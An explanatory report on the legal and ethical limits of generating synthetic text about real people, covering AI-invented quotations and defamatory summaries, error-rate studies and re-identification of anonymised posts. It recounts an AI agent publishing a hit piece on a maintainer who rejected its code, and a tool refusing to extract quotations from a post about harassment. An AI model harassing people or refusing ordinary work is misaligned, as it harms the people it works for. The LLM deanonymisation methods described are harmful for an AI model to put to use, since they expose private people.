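# Legal and ethical limits on generating synthetic text about real people from news and social media

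## What is synthetic text about real people, and how is it made?

In this report, synthetic text is text that a language model writes from a news item or social media post about real people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue or answer the text it is given, which is called the prompt. It can use a news story to write a summary, an invented quotation, or a version of the story with different events. It can also use someone's posts to write more like them.

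The depicted person is the real person whom the new text describes or speaks for. The source author is the person who wrote the post or article used to generate it. They can be the same person, as when someone asks Reddit for help with a hacked account, or strangers, as when a reporter covers someone's arrest.

Several sets of rules affect such text. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if others could single them out, by name or by a combination of details, using means they are reasonably likely to use. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that reach other people and damage someone's reputation. In research ethics review, a committee weighs a study's risks to people and decides whether to approve it. In the United States, this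 committee is called an institutional review board (IRB).

### From source item to release

The steps are much the same whatever the purpose. Someone collects source items, perhaps strips out the names, writes a prompt, runs the model, then filters the output and releases it.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) used most of these steps to build *HelpBench*, a test of how well models advise people on digital privacy and safety. They started with three million Reddit posts that earlier research had sorted by topic, and drew 100 at random for each of nine topics. Two researchers read the sample and removed posts that had no clear question or asked for help with something like hacking another person, which left 450. The team then instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to keep each post's meaning and rough length, change its wording and style, and drop the title and any greeting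 to the forum. They checked every rewrite by hand and removed or altered names, ages and other details where they could. As intended, the rewrites described the same situations in different words, with an average overlap in three-word sequences of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers can also remove names before giving the text to the model. This matters because names left in the prompt reach whoever runs the model, even if no reader sees them. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) deleted handles, links, email addresses and phone numbers from posts on the social network Bluesky before a model turned the posts into first-person life stories.

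How the text is released varies most of all. Rahimzadeh and colleagues published their life stories under a research-only licence. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset of Wikipedia discussions for testing models that play particular people, requires users to identify themselves and state their purpose before they get access. A news product, by contrast, may publish its output directly to the public.

### Four kinds of output

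Some synthetic text reports on real people. In December 2025 the Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast, which turns the paper's journalism into audio scripts for AI hosts. It tailors the scripts to what each listener has read (OPB, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). Within 48 hours, staff had found misattributed and invented quotations (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). Between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed the paper's own tests before launch (Tani, 2025, *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product*). Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the share with serious errors was probably lower. The Post still launched the tool and labelled it a work in progress.

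An invented quotation belongs to a second kind of synthetic text, text that attributes made-up words to a real person. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme Question Time as the British politicians, journalists and business people who had been asked them on air. They then showed real and invented answers to 948 people in Britain, who rated the invented answers as more authentic. The gap was moderate when participants saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. Participants also judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from what the person had really said, but this had almost no bearing on how authentic they found an answer.

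Rewritten posts, the third kind, replace real ones in a dataset. One question in HelpBench, for example, comes from someone who appears in a YouTube video without having agreed to it. After a privacy complaint, the uploader only restricted the video to paying members. The question describes a real person's problem, but its exact words don't appear on Reddit. Researchers use the word "fidelity" for how closely synthetic text resembles the real text it replaces. The desire for high fidelity is in tension with the desire to hide the original writer.

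The last kind is the invented scene based on a real event. Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, list the facts in a real article, change one, and rewrite the article to match. One original article reported that the climate activist Greta Thunberg had asked young protesters to move their demonstrations online because of the coronavirus. In the new version, she advises against using technology during breaks and recommends a tea break "with StressFreeTea". The rewrite keeps the accurate sentences about her earlier protests around the false ones.

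### Why people make it

Researchers who collect social-media posts often cannot share them. In *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025) point to privacy and legal limits that apply even to public posts. Many shared Twitter datasets contain only tweet IDs. Retrieving their text has become much more expensive, and researchers cannot retrieve deleted tweets. A synthetic dataset that behaved like the original would let other researchers check the work without exposing the people in the original data.

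Others want training material for classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as real and fake news. The studies that Tari and colleagues review report both gains on rare categories and poor results where the category is a matter of judgement. Sittar and colleagues tested their fabricated articles, including one in which a real activist advertises tea, as training data for a classifier named BERT. When synthetic items made up a tenth of the training data, BERT's score at spotting ordinary fake news rose only from 0.778 to 0.789 out of 1. When they made up three tenths, it fell to 0.432.

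A third use is simulation. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used their life stories to answer opinion surveys in place of human respondents, and kept the record of who follows whom so that others could study the network. Some work simulates individual users. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), for example, models write new tweets on behalf of real people.

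News companies have a commercial reason to offer personalisation. A product manager at one of the Post's rivals told Tani that it is among the features users request most.

### What real posts add to a prompt

A model can write plausible news without a source text. In *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025) gave LLaMA 3 only a general description, asking for batches of 30 to 50 negative headlines of about eight words each, aimed at no particular group. By their measures, the results matched real headlines except for a marked difference in the use of proper nouns, which include people's names. Such a description doesn't introduce any particular person, but the model may still produce a name from its training.

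Including real posts in the prompt gives the model much more to imitate. In one of their templates, Tari and colleagues gave the model three posts and asked for two new ones, "keeping them true to their content and writing style". The imitations reproduced topics and platform habits such as hashtags fairly well, but often lost the anger. Of the real Facebook posts about the 2022 US midterm elections, 31.6% were negative in tone, against 16.6% of the imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models tested are now old, so the gap may well have narrowed.

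When a prompt contains enough posts from one user, the output starts to describe that user. Rahimzadeh and colleagues took 250 life stories that their model had generated from users' posts, split them into single claims and checked each claim against the posts behind it. The posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had worked from fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it had more than 200. The posts contradicted or could not confirm the remaining claims, which were also told in the first person. The stories averaged 0.22 internal contradictions each, against 0.96 for an earlier method that used no real posts. Using real posts therefore makes the stories more realistic but also creates the privacy problem, because most of the claims match what a real person has posted. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say that their tool is for simulating populations and that its output should not be read as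 a portrait of any individual.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how much private information people's posts give away, takes a middle course. It uses a private collection of real posts only to learn general patterns, such as the situations people post about and the clues they tend to leave. The invented users follow those patterns, and the released data contains no real posts.

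### The people and companies involved

Grammarly's "expert review" tool involved most of the possible parties. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), paying users received AI feedback "inspired by" named writers and scholars, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. The company does not appear to have sought their permission. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, both generated the text and published it. The providers were the outside companies that supplied the language models, and the reader was the paying user. The journalist Julia Angwin was a depicted person, and also a source author because the tool traded on her published work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026), she learned of it from another journalist's reporting. She sued in March 2026. Superhuman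 withdrew the tool and called her claims meritless.

Bystanders, people whom the source mentions in passing, are easier to overlook. The uploader in the YouTube question is one example. *Wiki-Talkie* masks the usernames of third parties in its comments, though only "to the extent possible". Synthetic text can also affect people who were never in the source. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) presents a method for rewriting Reddit posts about poverty to defeat authorship attribution, which identifies a text's likely writer from its style and content. The paper warns that the rewriting may lead others to attribute a post to a different user who writes in a similar way.

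A source text's author and the person it depicts can want different things, and the law may give them different rights. The author may care about credit, payment or copyright, or about not being traced. The depicted person may want the account to be accurate, or want it removed. Some newspapers now license their archives to AI companies, but the people in the stories are not parties to those deals, which do not waive their rights over information about themselves. Similarly, rewording a post can hide who wrote it but leave everyone else in it as recognisable as before.

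### The nurse example

The rest of this report uses one invented case to show how the rules apply. A local newspaper reports that the only hospital in a small town has suspended a night nurse over missing medicines. The article does not name the nurse or mention any criminal charge or finding of theft.

A university researcher pastes the article into a prompt and asks a commercial language model for ten social-media posts in the nurse's voice. The researcher contacts neither the nurse nor the newspaper. The posts don't name the nurse, but they repeat the article's details about the night shift, the missing medicines and the town's only hospital. In some posts the nurse admits to taking the medicines, and in one the nurse blames a dependence on painkillers, though nothing in the article supports either statement. The researcher plans to put all ten posts in a dataset that anyone can download.

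The nurse is the depicted person, and the reporter is the source author. The researcher generates the text and will publish it, and the model's owner is the provider. The other nurses on the night shift are bystanders, and some of the dataset's readers may live in the town.

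## How can generated text harm the person it depicts?

Errors in generated text harm people when they falsely attribute a crime, a quotation or an illness to someone. Many other errors, such as the wrong opening year for a museum, harm nobody. Generated text can also do harm when every reader knows it is false, and perhaps even when hardly anyone reads it.

### How false claims about people arise

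A language model learns which words tend to appear together, so it can link a crime in a court report to the wrong person named there, such as a victim, a witness or the reporter. The German journalist Martin Bernklau covered trials for years. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to the model's statistics, which linked his name to the crimes he had reported on. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* points out that lawyers and judges run the same risk. Victims and witnesses whose names recur in the coverage of a case presumably do too.

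Bernklau struggled to get the error removed. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because no real person could count as the author. The accusations disappeared from Copilot's answers after a Bavarian data-protection official contacted Microsoft, but they returned a few days later.

A summary can also merge two people who share a name. Ordinary search results can mix them up too, but the reader sees separate links and may notice that these concern different people. In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax, in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of what its leaders had read about him in Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. The summary falsely said that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of attempting to assault a minor, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The material came from articles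 about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported. Google and the First Nation both apologised. MacIsaac feared for his safety, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), and he has since sued Google. Companies can be misidentified too. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes two publishers that AI Overviews confused with disreputable firms.

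A model can invent a quotation by paraphrasing what someone said and putting quotation marks around the paraphrase. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) with the BBC, includes examples. A British union leader had told the BBC that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but the chatbot Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". The same answer contained two more quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to the country's president, although the article it cited had the right name.

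Models can also infer a sensitive trait and state it as fact. News stories and posts contain many clues about health, politics and religion, and a model asked for a complete portrait of someone may use them to fill gaps. The generated text can then omit qualifiers such as "probably" or "some critics think". When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer presented the gesture as part of his "appeals" to white supremacist and antisemitic communities. Gemini had taken this from a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets". Readers can look up what others have written about Musk, but for a private person the generated text may be the only account available.

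Generated text can present old events as current. Copilot used a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the study, found that assistants often combine articles from different dates into a single misleading story. In a story about an arrest, confusing the order of events can make someone the police cleared years ago look like a current suspect. Even an accurate summary can harm someone by showing a minor offence to people who would never have searched a newspaper archive for it.

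Finally, other systems can copy a false claim. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, tested this by publishing a blog post that said he had won a hot-dog-eating championship, which never took place. A day later, Google's AI ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples involve "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article. The trick presumably worked because no other page covered the subject. Most private people also have no other pages about them, and employers and landlords do search for their names.

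### The Ars Technica quotations

A case in February 2026 involved several of these routes to harm. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. He rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

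The technology news site Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February without contacting Shambaugh, who read the article and found quotations attributed to him that he had never written. By 15 February the site had withdrawn the article. In a note to readers, its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", which the site's policy did not allow. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

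Shambaugh first guessed that a model had made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. The reporter said he was ill with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post, but the tool refused because the post discussed harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and didn't check it against the original. If his account is right, the model was given the real words and still produced different ones, so each quotation still needs to be checked even when a model has the source text.

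In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh notes that one AI system attacked him and a second then invented quotes from him while a journalist was writing about the attack. In the invented quotes, he warns that false content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". The quotes were not embarrassing, and he seems to agree with them, but he still objected. A major news outlet had published them, and the next system to search for his name might treat them as reliable.

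### Victims, families and groups

If one of the children in the abuse trials that Bernklau covered looked up the case as an adult and read that the reporter had committed the crime, the answer would have reminded them of the abuse and named the wrong person as the abuser. Bereaved relatives can have a similar experience. After the wrestler Hulk Hogan died, a man in Toronto asked Google when it had happened, and the AI Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of his death. A relative would have had more reason to be upset than the man, who was only confused. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of distress, but errors that models already make could cause it if a victim or relative read them.

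Generated text can also stigmatise a group. If a researcher asks for a hundred posts by people in poverty, and the model makes a third of the writers drug users because the association is common in its training data, readers may come away with a worse opinion of poor people even if no real person is recognisable. The distortion can also be flattering. The imitation Facebook posts described earlier were negative in tone about half as often as the real ones, so a study that relied on them would make voters look more content than they were. In either case, the people described have little chance to object because no single post is about any of them.

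### When nobody needs to believe it

MacIsaac lost a concert because someone believed the summary, and many people trust such summaries. In research that the BBC published alongside the EBU study, just over a third of adults in Britain, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw around the internet sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post and had not read his account or the full discussion. His estimate is only an impression, but it is plausible.

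Generated text can also harm a person when readers don't believe it. Copilot's answers about Bernklau included his full address, his phone number and, on request, a route to his home. Even a reader who knew the accusations were false would have learned where he lived. Giving these details alongside the accusations was dangerous because a reader might have believed them.

Harassment can harm its target even when the audience doesn't believe it. Three quarters of the commenters may have taken Shambaugh's side, but he still had to spend days answering an attack that took almost no effort to produce. He argues that one person with a hundred agents could now do this to thousands of people. He is predicting from a single case and is not a neutral party, but such attacks do take far less effort to produce than to answer.

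Attributing invented words to a real person is the hardest of these harms to assess. Julia Angwin would have grounds to object to Grammarly's "expert review" even if its users understood that she had never read their drafts. Bernklau told a German broadcaster that Copilot's answers violated his "human dignity", Futurism reported. Satirists have always invented speeches for politicians, who have a public role to mock and a platform from which to answer, and most people arguably regard this as healthy. The objection is stronger when the words are attributed to a private person, and stronger still when they are a confession.

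### How often the errors occur

The broadest evidence on news comes from the EBU and BBC study. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as links that don't support the claim, were the most common (31%). Accuracy matters more to the people in the news, and 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

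The raters may have been strict, because they were judging the treatment of their own journalism and worked for organisations that compete with these products for readers. Still, the published examples, such as answers that named Pope Francis as the current pope a month after his death, are hard to dispute. The study's age is a bigger limitation, since ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the data, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%.

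The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. When the EBU called for new rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Chatbots did better in a smaller test from August 2026. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories. The AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026). Because the questions were about foreign propaganda, the results show little about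 how chatbots treat ordinary people such as schoolteachers or shop owners.

AI Overviews reach over two billion people by Google's count, far more than chatbots do, and many of those people never chose to use AI. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false Overviews. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports the ruling and cites a recent study of the Overviews' accuracy, which appears to be an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

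Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (The Decoder) explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Accuracy on everyday searches is therefore probably higher. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. Someone trying to trace a claim about themselves may care more about whether the links support the answers. Among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

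A larger academic study avoids some of these problems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and collected every Overview that appeared. They used a model to split the text into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages Google had cited for it. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

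The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. For another 1.4%, the pages conflicted with one another, and for 2.7%, a page contradicted the claim. The researchers did not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather figures also counted as errors only because the pages had changed before the researchers captured them. The true rate for ordinary searches may therefore be well below 11%. Contradicted claims are still especially troubling, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice the error.

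### What the error rates leave out

None of these studies measured harm to named individuals. The EBU's common questions concerned figures such as Elon Musk and Viktor Orbán, who appear often in models' training data. Even for them, excluding sourcing problems, 14% of answers about where Musk comes from had a significant problem, compared with 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which favour people already in the news. They found that 48% of searches beginning with "who" produced an Overview, but did not report how often a claim about a person was false.

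An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. If 9% of answers are wrong, most people may never be described falsely. A few, such as people who share a name with someone notorious or reporters who have written many crime stories, may be described falsely nearly every time someone looks them up.

Checking claims against their sources can also miss the worst errors. The articles behind the MacIsaac summary described a man called MacIsaac with convictions for sexual offences. A checker that compared the summary with those articles might have marked the claim as supported, even though the articles were about a different man. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether readers come to believe the errors they see.

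MacIsaac's cancelled concert shows that a single false summary can lose someone work. Error rates don't measure how often this kind of harm occurs, and nobody knows how many people it has affected. Any count would miss people who never learn why they lost a job or a tenancy.

### A dataset that few people read

The products in these incidents reach the general public. A research dataset may have only a few dozen downloads, and most people who download it will feed it to a program without reading it, so it is less clear whether it can harm anyone.

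There is a good case that the harm is negligible. The text would damage someone's reputation only if a reader opened the right row out of thousands, recognised the person and believed the text despite documentation that a model wrote it. Each step is unlikely, and all three together are very unlikely. If the row began as a news story, far more people have already read the original. The depicted person will probably never learn that the dataset exists. Sharing the dataset also lets other scientists check the work, and if synthetic posts were off limits, some researchers would share real ones, which expose people more.

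The harm depends partly on who reads the text. MacIsaac lost his concert because of the people organising it, and the size of Google's audience made no difference. One reader who is the person's employer, former partner or neighbour can do more damage than ten thousand strangers, and is also the most likely to recognise the person and go looking. Small risks also add up across a dataset. If it depicts 10,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, we should expect about ten of them to suffer it.

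The audience can also change after a dataset is released. Someone can copy an open dataset to a website without its documentation, and a search engine can then index the copy. Companies may also train models on the dataset. A model is unlikely to memorise one row among billions of documents, so the training risk is small for most people. That risk grows if the dataset contains many invented posts about the same person, or if little else exists about them online.

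People disagree more about whether generated text can harm someone when no reader believes it. If nobody reads an invented confession, it doesn't damage the person's relationships or cause them distress. Some would say that the researcher has still wronged them by using their misfortune as material and attributing a confession to them. Others would say that a wrong with no effect on anyone's life is too slight to weigh against useful research. The first view is more persuasive when the researcher could easily have changed the details, because then the intrusion served no purpose.

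Most rows in most datasets are likely to do negligible harm, especially where users must apply for access. The risk is greatest where a row invents something damaging about a recognisable person and anyone can download the file. Such rows may be rare, and a researcher can usually find them before release by searching for crimes, illnesses and confessions, then fix them with little effort.

### The nurse example

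The ten posts contain two of the errors described above. They attribute an invented confession to the nurse, and one of them states a dependence on painkillers as fact. The newspaper reported only a suspension, so a colleague who recognised the story and believed the posts would think worse of the nurse than the article justified. Even a colleague who didn't believe them would be reminded of the suspension. Readers might also identify the wrong person, since several nurses work nights at the hospital. A small readership would do little to protect the nurse if it included the hospital manager deciding whether to end the suspension.

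## Can people still be recognised after names are removed or posts rewritten?

Readers can often still recognise a person from wording that survived a rewrite, from the facts in the text, or from the person's writing style. Rewriting by a language model makes each of these clues harder to use, but the safest versions of a text tend to be the least informative.

### Wording, facts and style

The simplest way to identify someone is to paste a sentence from the synthetic text into a search engine. If the model copied a distinctive phrase from a public post, the search may find the original post and the account that published it. A thorough paraphrase mostly prevents this. The rewritten help requests in HelpBench, for example, shared almost no three-word sequences with the Reddit posts they came from.

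Those rewrites kept the writer's situation, though, which can be as distinctive as a phrase. Many people work as film critics and many have moved to Canada, but perhaps only one film critic moved there in 2019 after twenty years at the same newspaper. Anyone who knows these facts from elsewhere, such as a professional profile or an office conversation, can identify the writer.

Writing style is a less visible clue to who wrote a post. People keep many of their habits of punctuation, spelling, word choice and emoji use when they change accounts. Authorship attribution software is trained on texts by known writers to detect these habits and predict who wrote a new text.

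Wording and style point to the source author, but facts can point to anyone the text describes, including someone who has never posted anything.

### Searching for surviving phrases

Jangra, De and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, wanted to share examples of people revealing personal information online. They started with 1,183 posts by active members of a large LGBT forum on Reddit, so exposing the writers could have done serious harm. Three small models rewrote the posts, changing details such as age, job and location while keeping the tone. To test the dataset, the team searched Google for each synthetic post and compared it with any Reddit pages among the top ten results. They discarded posts that scored above 0.5 on METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1. This removed 50 of 2,938 posts.

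The test takes little effort and is worth running, but a pass means only that Google did not find the wording. A friend might still recognise the story, and attribution software might still identify the writer. The team had asked the models to match each post's style, and measured the similarity at between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1. Measures of this type give high scores to most pairs of texts, so these scores may overstate how exposed the writers are.

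### Matching the facts

Identifying someone by matching facts used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people because nobody would spend that long on them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that a language model with web search can now do it for $1 to $4 a person. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and handles. The search model then tried to identify the user. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to answer for the rest.

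The team also tried the reverse, starting from a named person and looking for that person's pseudonymous account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Researchers score such attacks on precision, the share of guesses that are right, and recall, the share of people found. An attacker can raise precision by guessing only when confident, but this lowers recall. At 99% precision, the best version still found 45.1% of the 987 people. A statistical method that predates language models found 0.1%.

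These figures probably overstate the danger to someone trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts may also post more about themselves. The researchers expect the low rate of wrong guesses to hold better for other people, because a cautious attacker can decline to answer.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether people can be identified from synthetic text. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, and collected facts from web pages those people had linked to. A model then wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups still identified 47% to 48% of the people. Because the interviews were invented, there was no original wording to search for or real style to match, so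 the identifications relied on the facts in the text.

Three of the models could identify 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training, so taking a page offline would not prevent this. However, all 822 people had a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against reading their results as the risk to an average person.

A model may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked records to real people while doing ordinary analysis. The researchers also repeated a well-known experiment that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to individuals. In the version with the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

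### Removing names and changing details

The usual first defence is software that finds and masks names, places, dates and organisations. Wen and Li tried it on 143 of their interviews that at least one model had already identified. After masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. The software had little to mask because the identifying details were in ordinary phrasing, such as a description of someone's role next to a project and the years it took. Masking cut the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text cut it to 45.9%.

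Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better. It brought the average down to 34.2%, and no model could identify 44 of the 143 people. At least one model still identified each of the others, partly because the edits missed some mentions of a detail. Some models also detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less useful for research. A study of how teachers use AI, for example, would be unreliable if the software had changed half of the teachers' occupations.

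Abstraction replaces a detail with a vaguer one that is still true, so that "a biochemist in Toronto" becomes "a scientist". It is hard to know which details to blur. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, present a method called AURA, which first has a model with web search look for details that could identify the person, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. They compared it with simpler defences on 53 real interviews whose subjects they had identified, using three different models as attackers. To measure how much useful content each defence preserved, they checked how much another model could still recover about the interviewees and their views from the protected text.

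| Defence | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser, using repeated rewrites | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones, presumably because they also told the model what to preserve. Someone who just asks a chatbot to anonymise a post can expect a result in the range of those two rows. AURA offers the best balance between protecting people and preserving information, though it loses about a quarter of the information. However, its creators ran the comparison, and 53 interviews is a small sample.

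Another option is to instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone. In Wen and Li's test, this cut the average success rate to 21.6%, a larger reduction than any change to the text achieved. The person releasing a dataset can't rely on it, though, because the attacker writes the instructions. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name during its search.

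Existing protections also become less effective as models improve. On the same 143 interviews, with no protection beyond the original removal of identifiers, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42.0% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95.1%. A dataset that passes every test when it is released may fail a year later, after other people have downloaded copies.

### Matching the style

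Tari and Iamnitchi (2026), in *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*, tested whether software could trace synthetic posts to the people whose posts a model had imitated. They used about 116,000 Instagram posts in Dutch and English, published by 132 Dutch influencers between 2011 and 2023. They set aside 1,216 posts as source material and trained a RoBERTa-large classifier on others. The classifier named the right author for 81% of real posts it hadn't seen.

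They then had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, write synthetic posts from the sample in two ways. In the first, the model was given real posts as examples and wrote new ones matching their content and style. In the second, it took on the persona of a famous twentieth-century writer, such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf, and rewrote the posts in that writer's voice. The researchers hoped that giving many influencers the same voice would make it impossible to tell them apart.

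| Posts | Correct attributions | Hashtags per post | Topics shared with real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 2.89 | n/a |
| Gemini, examples | 29.7% | 2.00 | 17 |
| Gemini, persona | 22.8% | 1.28 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, persona | 22.2% | 0.85 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, examples | 21.4% | 1.38 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 21.0% | 1.41 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, persona | 16.5% | 0.71 | 5 |

Someone guessing at random among the 132 people would be right 0.8% of the time. Always naming the most prolific influencer, who wrote 6,018 of the posts, would be right about 5% of the time. Even for the best-protected posts, the 16.5% accuracy was about three times that second rate, and for the worst-protected posts it was nearly six times.

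The more realistic synthetic posts were easier to trace because the features that make a post realistic often also identify its author. The classifier read whole posts, including hashtags, tagged friends and subject matter. When Gemini worked from examples, it kept the most hashtags and covered the most real topics, which gave the classifier the most clues. DeepSeek's literary rewrites dropped most of the hashtags and introduced ten topics that the real posts didn't cover. They were the hardest to trace and probably the least useful for studying influencers.

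The pattern is clear only at the extremes. The four middle results lie within two percentage points of each other, which could easily be chance with a sample of this size. GPT-4o's imitations shared 14 topics with the real posts but leaked no more than its literary rewrites did. The personas may have failed to help GPT-4o because it didn't write consistently in them. For half of the ten writers, GPT-4o's posts in one voice were no more similar to each other than its posts in general.

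Influencers are easy to identify because they build a brand on repeated phrases and themes, and the attacker had only 132 candidates to choose from. The 81% is also weighted towards people who post a lot, and on a score that gives every author equal weight, the classifier reached only 0.58 out of 1. Ordinary users with a few dozen posts would be harder to trace.

However, the classifier was trained only on real posts, and a determined attacker could train one on disguised text. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) reports that doing so restored accuracy to within 5% of its level on undisguised text. The disguises in that work predate today's language models, but it is probably still true that testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it can make the defence look better than it is.

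### Many texts from one account

Weak clues to an author's identity add up across posts. If a punctuation habit makes a post twice as likely to come from one user as from another, a single post proves very little. Ten posts that each provide a separate clue of that strength make the first user 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely to be the author. Real posts repeat the same habits, so the evidence still grows, but more slowly. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* cites a Reddit experiment by Bao and Carpuat in which the true author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

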